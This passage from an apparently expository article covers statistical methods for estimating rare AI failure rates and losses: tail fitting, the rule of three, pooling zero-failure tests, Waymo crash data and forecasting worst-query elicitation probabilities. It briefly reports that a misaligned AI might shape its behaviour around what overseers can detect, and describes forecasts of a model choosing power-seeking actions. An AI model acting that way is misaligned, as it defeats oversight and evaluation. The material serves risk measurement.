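The near-perfect match was partly luck, because two errors cancelled. The logarithmic mapping puts more losses close to the bound than a simple cut-off does, so with the correct ξ of 1.25 it would have given a mean of about 6,880, which is 16% too high. But the fit slightly underestimated ξ, at 1.22, which lowered the result. The standard error of ξ was 0.07, so its 95% interval corresponds to shadow means from about 2,400 to 12,700. Assuming a bound makes the mean finite but leaves most of the uncertainty about the tail.

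### Objections to extrapolating

Chen and Wang accept that all financial losses are finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a bound or a thinner tail can give varying or even misleading results. When the mean may be infinite, they recommend methods based on ranked losses rather than averages. An evaluator could follow this advice by reporting the probability of a loss above $1 million, which is finite for any ξ.

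The right bound also depends on whose losses the estimate covers. Cirillo and Taleb count only the bank's own losses, not damage that spreads to others. If an AI agent destroys customers' data, the operator can lose no more than its net worth, but its customers can lose more than that. An insurer can use the policy limit as H. A regulator who used the operator's net worth would leave out the customers' losses above that amount, which is the harm that most needs regulating.

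Even when losses are bounded, pooling is not always worthwhile. Chen and Wang describe a model in which pooling a few bounded but very heavy-tailed risks makes insurers worse off, and only pooling many of them helps. Insurers may then never start pooling, because no small group gains by doing so.

A more basic problem is that the theorem describes a limit, and real thresholds may be far from it. For the lognormal distribution discussed earlier, which closely resembles the agent with α = 1.1 but has a mean of only $633, the limiting ξ is 0. Yet a generalized Pareto distribution matched to it just above the threshold for the worst 10% of failures has a ξ of about 0.81, and at the threshold for the worst 1%, ξ is still about 0.70. Extrapolating from the 10% threshold would give a mean of $810 and a 20% chance of a million-dollar loss in 10,000 failures, when the true chance is about 3%.

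Checking whether ξ stays level as the threshold rises is unlikely to reveal the problem. With 10,000 failures, only 100 exceed the higher threshold, so the standard error of ξ there is about 0.17, which is larger than the drift from 0.81 to 0.70.

### Imagined events and expert estimates

For AI, the usual obstacle is a lack of losses to fit. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose supplementing the record with imagined events. They start from the same compound model that banks used. If N events occur in a period and event i costs Zᵢ, the total loss is

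Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. When N and the losses are independent, the expected total is the event rate multiplied by the mean severity.

One team writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its annual probability and its cost. An agency adds the results to estimates from observed events, publishes the total and commissions another scenario. This procedure is based on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, an event that has never happened.

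Suppose an operator estimates from its records that it loses $11 million a year. In a scenario exercise, a team then imagines a faulty update that deletes customers' backups. The underwriters estimate that this has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $400 million in damage, which adds $4 million to the expected annual loss. If an analyst would have had a 25% chance of thinking of the scenario without the exercise, skipping it makes the estimate $3 million too low on average.

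Carpenter and colleagues prove that skipping speculation leads to underestimates in this way, but the proof treats the underwriters' estimates as right on average. They recognise that frightening stories may inflate estimates, and keep the writers and underwriters separate so that the underwriters can assign an implausible story a very low probability. The mathematics also assumes that severity has a finite mean and a moment-generating function, a formula that gives all its moments. No distribution with a power-law tail has a moment-generating function. They measure the benefits of speculation by the variance of the total, which would be infinite for both agents in the agent-task example.

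*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also relies on expert judgment. It estimates the annual harm from each of nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. Nine security experts estimated these quantities for ransomware attacks on small companies, and language models playing the part of experts estimated them for the other eight kinds. For each quantity, the human experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value was in between. They disagreed much more about quantities such as damage than about probabilities.

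Murray and colleagues turned each damage estimate into a PERT distribution, which has a lower bound a, a most likely value m and an upper bound b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

If b is far above m, the mean is roughly b/6, so it depends mainly on the upper bound, which an expert's range determines only loosely. With a = $100 and m = $150, raising b from $50,000 to $100,000 increases the mean from about $8,500 to $16,800.

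The distribution also describes uncertainty about the *average* damage per attack, not the spread of damage between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's estimate of the mean should in principle include rare catastrophes, but that people find it hard to judge intuitively how likely or how large these are. Damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and they expect that modelling the tail separately would make the estimates more accurate. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

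One way to model the tail separately would be to ask experts for two points on the severity curve, such as the losses that one failure in 10 and one in 1,000 exceed. For the agent with α = 1.1, the correct answers are $811 and about $53,400. The tail index follows from their ratio:

α = ln(100)/ln(53,400/811) = 1.1.

If an expert's estimate of the rarer loss were half the correct figure, α would be 1.32 and the mean about $590, while an estimate of double the correct figure would give α = 0.94 and an infinite mean. Few experts could estimate a one-in-1,000 loss to within a factor of two, so this approach is better for showing how uncertain the mean is than for estimating it.

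### Losses that a fitted tail can't foresee

A tail model allows for losses larger than any in the data. It therefore avoids the simplest form of what Carpenter and colleagues, following Taleb, call the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. But it still assumes that future losses will come from the same process as past ones.

Suppose the agent with α = 1.5 has a hidden fault that causes a $10 million loss in one failure out of 100,000. The fault raises the mean loss per failure from $300 to $400. A record of 10,000 failures has a 90% chance of containing no such loss, and in that case even a perfect fit to the record would give a mean of $300. Imagining scenarios might help, though Murray and colleagues say that a completely new kind of AI-enabled attack would need a different method from theirs.

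Old data can be misleading after a system changes. Suppose an operator has 10,000 failures from a retired release with α = 1.5 and adds 100 from a new release with α = 1.1. About ten of the old release's losses exceed $10,000, compared with an expected 0.6 from the new release, so the fitted tail would mostly describe the retired software. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might change its behaviour in response to what its overseers are prepared to detect, and might favour harmful actions that nobody has yet imagined. Its past losses could then be a poor guide to future ones even if nobody had changed the software.

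Losses may also be dependent. Carpenter and colleagues note that attacks can come in a series once someone discovers a weakness, and that damage to one sector can spread to others. Suppose the 10,000 failures in the agent-task example come from 200 faults, each of which hits 50 tasks at once and costs the same in every task. The expected total doesn't change, but the chance that at least one fault costs more than $1 million is higher than the chance that at least one independent failure does. It rises from 1% to 7% at α = 1.5, and from 33% to 45% at α = 1.1. The evaluator also has only 200 independent losses, so the standard error of ξ is about seven times what a calculation based on 10,000 would give. Treating each fault's losses as one observation, as with the connected runs earlier, corrects both errors if the records show which failures had a common cause.

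## Pooling failure rates when many tests show no failure

Evaluators can't fit a tail model without observed losses, and many safety tests record none. They then have only a count of zero failures, and how reassuring that is depends on the number of trials.

Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

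(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). An operation that has gone well 100 times in a row could still have a complication rate as high as 3%. The rule requires independent trials, so a group of connected runs counts as one trial. If a judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.3/n.

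In the agent-task example, a test of 10,000 tasks with no loss above $1 million gives an upper limit of 3 such losses per 10,000 tasks. At α = 1.1, the true rate is one per 2.5 million, which is 750 times lower than that limit. To lower the limit to the true rate, an evaluator would need 7.5 million tasks without such a loss.

The limit is a poor input for further calculations. Multiplying 3 in 10,000 by $1 million gives $300 per task, when the agent's true expected loss is $11. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions later, and recommends candid estimates instead, starting from a prior distribution that includes everything already known. If earlier releases suggest a rate of about 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator gives that as much weight as 10,000 tasks of testing, then 10,000 new tasks without a failure lower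 the estimate to 1 in 20,000. Using a prior meant to contain no information still requires a choice, because two common ones give average failure rates of about 1/n and 0.5/n after n tasks without a failure.

Adding the limits together gives an even more pessimistic estimate, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an evaluator tests for ten kinds of failure, each on its own 10,000 tasks, and finds none. The 95% limit for each kind is 3 in 10,000, so the ten limits add up to 30 in 10,000. But if the ten rates added up to that much, the chance of seeing no failures in all ten tests would be 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion. The correct 95% limit for the sum is also 3 in 10,000.

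### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That distance is three divided by the human rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

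Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that 50 million of those miles came in the last three months, so the fleet probably passed 275 million in early July. That doesn't show that the cars match human drivers on deaths, because the 275 million miles must contain no death and Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

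The mileage is enough to estimate the rate of a wider category, crashes that cause a serious injury or a death. Waymo reports 0.01 of these per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The published percentages imply three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is 15% of the human figure.

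Three of the five areas had no such crash, and the company lists each as a 100% reduction. The rule of three shows how differently the three records should be read:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
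| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that the cars are safer there. In Atlanta, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record. Austin is borderline, because using a two-sided 95% interval replaces 3 with 3.7 and raises the upper limit to about 0.175, just above the human rate. Pooling the three areas gives an upper limit of 0.03, but that limit applies to their average, which is mostly determined by Los Angeles, so it provides little evidence about Atlanta.

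These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a difference in the same direction. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The 68% combines reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco with an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small.

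Waymo's total also covers every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Measuring the rate of the software's own mistakes would require a different count. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticizes aggregate safety dashboards because they can understate the importance of unusual cases.

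The total also pools many software releases. A release that had driven 50 million miles without a death would have an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate, and only evidence carried over from older releases could lower it. Most other companies don't have to disclose their mileage, so even this calculation is impossible for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report crashes, and cannot estimate how often any company's vehicles crash.

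### Combining three tests

Suppose three tests of the same chatbot give 0 failures in 100 trials, 0 in 1,000 and 3 in 10,000. The combined failure rate depends heavily on how the evaluator treats the two empty tests:

| Method | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| Average the three rates | 0.010% |
| Divide all failures by all trials | 0.027% |
| Leave out the empty tests | 0.030% |
| Add half a failure to each empty test, then average the rates | 0.19% |

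The last figure is seven times the second and is too high to fit the data. A chatbot that failed 0.19% of the time would produce about 21 failures in 11,100 trials, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about one in a million. Most of the 0.19% comes from the smallest test, where counting an imaginary half failure in 100 trials gives a rate of 0.5%.

Adding half a failure is a continuity correction. Analysts use it because standard methods for combining studies work with the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is infinite when p is zero. These methods weight each test by the inverse of its variance, which for a test with a failures in n trials is about

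1/a + 1/(n − a).

This is also infinite when a is zero. With the correction, the weighted method gives 0.045% for the three tests, much closer to the pooled rate than the plain average is. But the weights still make little sense. Counting zero failures as half a failure gives a variance of about 2 whether the test had 100 trials or a million, so a small test with no failures counts as much as an enormous one.

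The result therefore depends on how the evaluator divides up the testing. If an evaluator runs 10,000 tasks without a failure and reports them as one test, the corrected rate is 0.005%. Reporting the same tasks as 100 tests of 100 tasks gives 0.5%. The correction also distorts comparisons. If an old release has no failures in 10,000 tasks and a new one has none in 100, the correction makes the new release look 100 times as dangerous.

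Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert argued in 2004 against routinely adding a constant, after simulating sets of clinical trials with few events. Corrections that allowed for the sizes of the two groups did better, as did logistic regression, which needs no correction. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, however, found that the Haldane correction, which adds a half, did about as well in simulations as one that allows for group size, and that both were among the best corrections tested. But the two groups in each simulated trial were similar in size, with a ratio between 0.84 and 2.04. AI evaluations can easily differ in size by a factor of 100, as in the comparison of releases above.

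### The double arcsine

A transformation that is defined at zero makes the correction unnecessary. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2009), in *Why add anything to nothing?*, proposed the arcsine for comparing treatments, arcsin √p. Its variance is about 1/(4n) whatever the failure rate, so a large empty test gets more weight than a small one. The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine, from 1950, keeps the variance steadier still by averaging two arcsines:

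θ = ½ [arcsin √(a/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((a + 1)/(n + 1))].

The formula for θ depends on the sample size n as well as the failure rate. A single test's θ is easy to convert back into a rate because its n is known, but a θ combined from several tests has no n of its own, so the analyst has to choose one. Analysts have usually chosen the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which lies close to the smallest of them.

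*Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) combined five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, each with between 29 and more than 200,000 participants. The arcsine, the logit and a logistic regression all gave about 1.95 infections per 1,000 people under the assumption of one common rate. The double arcsine gave 0.00, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.00, although the studies had found infections.

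The harmonic mean of the five sample sizes was 85. For a study of 85 people with no infections, θ is about 0.054, the smallest value possible at that sample size. The combined θ was 0.044, which is below that minimum and so corresponds to no infection rate, and the software returned zero. The same θ gave 1.49 infections per 1,000 people when the sample size was set to 1,000, and 1.94 when it was set to the arithmetic mean of the five sample sizes.

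The three chatbot tests have the same problem:

| Sample size used to convert back | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (270) | 0% |
| Ordinary mean (3,700) | 0.023% |
| Based on the combined variance (about 11,100) | 0.031% |

The method's defenders blame the first choice. Doi and Xu (2021), in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions*, object that Schwarzer and colleagues overlooked an alternative conversion from 2013, and present simulations that favour the method. The alternative, which gives the last row of the table, avoids the absurd zero.

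Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, reply that the problem arises earlier, when the test results are transformed, because the transform puts tests of different sizes on different scales. In the hepatitis data, one study found 32 cases among 16,557 people and another found 1 among 676. The first has the higher rate, 0.193% against 0.148%, but the lower transformed value, θ. Combining the two with the 2013 conversion gives 0.194%, higher than either study's rate.

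Their argument seems decisive, and the chatbot tests support it. The test with no failures in 100 trials has a higher θ (0.050) than the test with 3 failures in 10,000 (0.019). The combined rate of 0.031% is also slightly above the highest of the three observed rates, 0.030%. An ordinary arcsine avoids both problems and gives a combined rate of 0.024%.

Abdulmajeed, Chivese and Doi (2025), in *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis*, defend the double arcsine again with simulations that compare it with the logit. Schwarzer and colleagues had already agreed that the logit does badly in this kind of analysis when counts are small, so outperforming it doesn't answer Röver and Friede, who recommend the ordinary arcsine or a method with no transformation step. Researchers still use the double arcsine for the convenience that made it popular. A July 2026 review protocol, *Prevalence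 of eye diseases among prison inmates in Sub-Saharan Africa*, uses it partly because it can include studies with zero cases without a correction.

### Models for sparse counts

A binomial mixed model works with the counts directly. It assumes that test k has its own failure rate pₖ, and that the logits of these rates follow a bell curve:

aₖ ~ Binomial(nₖ, pₖ), with ln(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)) = μ + uₖ,

where uₖ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. An empty test enters the calculation as its actual probability, (1 − pₖ)^nₖ, so 1,000 clean trials are ten times as much evidence as 100. When τ is zero, the estimate is simply all failures divided by all trials. That is the result for the chatbot tests, 0.027%, because the failures are spread across the tests about as one common rate would predict.

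In the hepatitis data, Schwarzer and colleagues' mixed model also estimated τ as zero and gave a rate of 1.95 per 1,000. The standard weighted logit method, when it allowed rates to vary between studies, gave 4.27 per 1,000, with an interval from 1.29 to 14.01. Two studies, each with fewer than 50 people and one infection, distorted this result because the bell-curve approximation greatly overstated the certainty of their high rates.

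If τ is well above zero, the mixed model has the retransformation problem again. Converting μ into a rate gives the failure rate of the median test, and for rare failures the average rate is higher by a factor of about e^(τ²/2). The factor is 1.6 when τ is 1 and 7.4 when τ is 2. A beta-binomial model needs no conversion because it assumes that the rates themselves follow a beta distribution with parameters A and B, whose mean is A/(A + B).

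The beta-binomial also shows that a run of tests with no failures can be weak evidence about the average failure rate. If every test had a failure rate of 0.1%, about 37% of tests with 1,000 trials would have no failures. If the rates varied widely around the same average, following a beta distribution with A = 0.1 and B = 99.9, about 79% would have none.

Mixed models also need enough failures to give good estimates. *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* simulated comparisons between two groups, 20,000 times per scenario, and found that mixed models estimated the effect poorly when either group had too few events in total. A more elaborate fitting method did no better than a simpler one. *ZIBGLMM* adds a class of studies in which events cannot happen. Its simulated data included extra studies with no events, which should have favoured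 it, but it fitted better than the ordinary mixed model in only 54.5% of cases.

Little of this testing has involved failures as rare as those of a well-trained chatbot. The baseline risk in the *ZIBGLMM* simulations was 3%. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* compared 21 estimators, including mixed logistic and beta-binomial models, but only at true rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. For the three chatbot tests, the choice of statistical model matters less than the lack of data. Even if one rate applies to all three, three failures in 11,100 trials give a 95% interval from 0.006% to 0.08%.

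### A small class that causes most failures

The assumption of one rate is itself risky. Suppose 0.1% of the prompts a chatbot receives belong to a class on which it fails 1% of the time, perhaps because they are in a language its safety training hardly covered. On all other prompts it fails one time in a million. The overall failure rate is

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.000011,

or 11 per million, and the small class causes 91% of the failures.

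A test with 500 randomly chosen prompts has a 0.999^500, or 61%, chance of containing none of that class. Asking each prompt many times doesn't lower that chance. With 10,000 answers per prompt, a test that missed the class would collect 5 million answers and about five failures, for a rate of 1 per million. The usual 95% interval would be roughly 0.3 to 2.3 per million, which excludes the true rate of 11 per million. If the test included one prompt from the class, the estimate would be about 21 per million, and with two it would be about 41, so none of these estimates would be close to the true rate.

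The interval is wrong because it treats 5 million answers as independent when they come from only 500 prompts. Applying the rule of three to the prompts shows that a class of prompts absent from the test could make up as much as 0.6% of use. One answer to each of 5 million different prompts would give a far better estimate, with about 55 failures and a relative standard error of 13%. Repeated sampling is useful for measuring a given prompt's elicitation probability and for forecasting beyond a test in which nothing failed, but estimating an average over real use requires many different prompts.

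### Stratified sampling and real use

An evaluator who suspects which prompts are dangerous can test them separately. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the prompts into groups called strata, samples each one, and combines the results according to each stratum's share of real use:

overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …,

where Wₕ is the share of stratum h and pₕ its failure rate. With nₕ prompts from each stratum, answered once each, the variance of the estimate is the sum of Wₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ. It is smallest when nₕ is proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so a stratum deserves more testing than its share of use if its failures are common.

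For the chatbot, this means taking about 9% of the test prompts from the dangerous class, 90 times its share of use. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error falls from about 10.5 per million under random sampling to 3.5 per million. Random sampling would need about 900,000 prompts to reach the same standard error.

Without the weights, the 90 or so failures in such a test would give a rate of 900 per million, about 80 times the true rate, much as the impossible tasks inflated the pooled rate earlier. The failure rate on ordinary prompts is still hard to measure, because the 91,000 in the test would usually produce no failures. By the rule of three, their rate could then be as high as 33 per million, three times the true overall rate.

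Errors in the weights cause errors in the overall estimate. If the dangerous class makes up 0.1% of prompts but the evaluator assumes 0.2%, the estimate nearly doubles. Real use can also change after the test. If the chatbot becomes popular with speakers of the poorly covered language and the class grows to 1% of prompts, the overall rate rises from 11 to 101 per million, even though the model has not changed.

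Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses this kind of weighting. Crash rates vary within a city, so the company weights the human rate in each area by the miles its own cars drive there. Crashes are also more common late at night, but the company cannot weight by time of day because the public figures on human mileage are annual averages.

Doi and Xu make a related point against Schwarzer and colleagues' example. Weighting studies by precision suits studies that all measure the same quantity, but an analyst estimating how common a disease is across a whole population should weight by population. The same applies to the three chatbot tests. Suppose the test with 100 trials covered medical questions, which make up half of real use. Dividing all failures by all trials gives medical questions a weight of under 1%. With no failures in 100 trials, their failure rate could still be as high as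 3%, so they alone could contribute 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate, more than 50 times the pooled figure of 0.027%.

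## Forecasting a language model's worst failures from a smaller test

The rule of three uses only the fact that no trial failed. An evaluator can learn more from testing a language model, because a query that has so far produced only safe answers may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one (its elicitation probability). If the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the riskiest of 100,000 deployment queries probably has a higher one. Jones and colleagues use their Gumbel-tail method to estimate how much higher.

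### From ten scores to a forecast

Suppose an evaluator has m test queries and wants to forecast the worst-query risk among n deployment queries. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity, where the i-th highest score has an estimated rarity of i/(m + 1).
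4. Extend the line to a rarity of 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The first logarithm in step 2 turns a probability p into −ln p, which can be any positive number. The second turns that into a score that can be any real number, so the line never gives a probability above 1, however far the evaluator extends it.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the tail models described earlier, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of staying below x is exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). When x is large, the chance of exceeding it is therefore about e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm, −(x − μ)/β, is a straight line in x. Fitting this line is the same as fitting a generalized Pareto distribution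 to the scores with the shape ξ fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy, without proof, that elicitation scores behave this way. They point to the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error changes steadily with the logarithm of the computing power.

These are the ten highest results from an invented test of 1,000 queries:

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Estimated rarity |
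|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | −2.22 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | −2.32 | 1 in 501 |
| 3 | 0.000012 | −2.43 | 1 in 334 |
| 4 | 0.000009 | −2.45 | 1 in 250 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | −2.52 | 1 in 200 |
| 6 | 0.000003 | −2.54 | 1 in 167 |
| 7 | 0.0000025 | −2.56 | 1 in 143 |
| 8 | 0.0000018 | −2.58 | 1 in 125 |
| 9 | 0.0000012 | −2.61 | 1 in 111 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | −2.63 | 1 in 100 |

Least squares gives the line

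ln P(score > ψ) = −5.50ψ − 19.06.

Setting the left side to ln(1/n) and solving for ψ gives the forecasts:

| Deployment queries | Forecast score | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1.79 | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | −1.37 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.95 | 7.4% |

The riskiest query in the test would produce the behaviour once in 10,000 answers. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 deployment queries is about once in 50 answers.

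The same line gives the other two measures of deployment risk. Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulating the deployment, taking common elicitation probabilities from the test and rarer ones from the line. In this example, the chance of at least one bad output from 100,000 queries is about 14%, several times the risk from the worst query alone. To estimate the behaviour frequency, the evaluator starts from a score and uses the line to find how often queries exceed it. A query that produces the behaviour more than half the time has a score above 0.37, and by the line's estimate about one query in 1.4 billion does so.

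All of these forecasts depend on ten numbers, especially the first. If the riskiest query had an elicitation probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.9% to 15%, and the predicted share of queries that produce the behaviour more than half the time would rise from one in 1.4 billion to one in 3 million.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and on their base models. They collected up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, then used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and a separate 10,000 to 90,000 as the deployment. In the main experiments, p was the model's probability of producing one fixed harmful sentence, which a single run of the model gives exactly, without sampling.

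The average error in the worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a lognormal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 240. The Gumbel-tail method also gained much more from a larger test:

| Queries in the test | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, lognormal |
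|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

According to the paper, both methods get less accurate as the deployment grows. But in its results table, the Gumbel-tail error is smallest at 90,000 queries for three of the four test sizes. Each substance has only 100,000 queries, enough for one test and one 90,000-query deployment, so the low error at that size may be partly luck.

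Some forecasts also missed by much more than the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. The forecasts were more accurate for tests of 900 queries and deployments of 90,000, where 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

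For a safety decision, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the lognormal forecasts in 72%. The lognormal method does badly because it mostly describes average queries, and the worst queries can depart from that pattern. A modest error in the tail becomes a very large one in the behaviour frequency. The lognormal forecasts of that frequency were wrong by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, and the Gumbel-tail forecasts by about 0.8.

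The probability of one exact sentence is convenient to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is probably partly because the probabilities were much larger than those of exact sentences, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. For example, a forecast can't overestimate a true probability of 30% by more than a factor of about three. A developer may care more about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%, and the forecasts were right about that 75% of the time.

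They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions with up to 90,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The average error across all questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal method. When no prompt in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned action, which is when forecasts matter most, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively.

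When an evaluator estimates p by sampling instead of computing it exactly, a query with no harmful answers in the sample has an estimated p of zero, and so has no usable score. Picking the ten highest estimates also introduces the selection bias Reynolds pointed out for worst-case scores. Suppose all 1,000 test queries have a true elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. About 90 queries will show one harmful answer and about five will show two, so the ten highest estimates will be roughly five of 2% and five of 1%. The line through them forecasts a worst-query risk of 18% among 100,000 queries, when the true figure is 0.1%. The remedy is again to use half of the answers to choose the queries and the other half to estimate their probabilities, but the second half has to be large enough.

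### Eleven forecasts that were too low

A later test with real users' prompts was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. (Will Schwarzer is not the Schwarzer who criticised the double arcsine.) They defined p as the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the deployment had only eight times as many prompts as the test.

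To explain such errors, they split the difference between the forecast and the true highest score into three main parts:

forecast − true value ≈ rank noise + curvature − missing kinds of input.

Rank noise arises because nobody knows exactly how rare the highest test scores are. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,780 on the plot's logarithmic scale. For the tenth-highest score, the difference is only about 5%. The line therefore usually rises too steeply, which makes the forecast too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low.

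Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the size of this effect for a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891. With a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast is what one would expect for a deployment 2.7 times as large. They derive corrections that remove this bias exactly, but much of the random error remains, and the typical error is still like getting the deployment size wrong by a factor of 14. In the invented example, an error of that size could turn the forecast of 1.9% into 0.2% or 9%. The random error there would be even larger, because the line extends further beyond the test.

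The same problem appears in the agent-task example. Its losses follow a Pareto distribution, so the tail is perfectly straight when the score is the logarithm of the loss, and neither curvature nor missing kinds of failure can affect the forecast. Suppose an evaluator has 100 failures from the agent with α = 1.1 and uses the ten largest to forecast the loss that one failure in 10,000 exceeds. The true value is about $433,000. By the Hill formula, a slope estimated from ten losses has a standard error of about a third of its value. An error of that size would change the forecast to about $96,000 or $7.9 million, depending on its direction.

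The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs become rarer, as they do when scores follow a bell curve, and too low if they rise faster. The ten highest scores in a test can appear to follow a straight line even when scores for rarer inputs would curve away from it, just as the lognormal and Pareto losses compared earlier were hard to tell apart in a small sample.

Kinds of input missing from the test always push the forecast down. If a test of 500 prompts missed the small dangerous class from the previous section, its ten highest scores would all correspond to a failure chance of about one in a million, and the forecast would stay at that level for any deployment size. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain about 100 from that class, each with a 1% chance of failure, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 10,000. Since rank noise usually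 pushes forecasts up, the low forecasts on WildChat probably came from upward curvature, missing kinds of prompt, or both.

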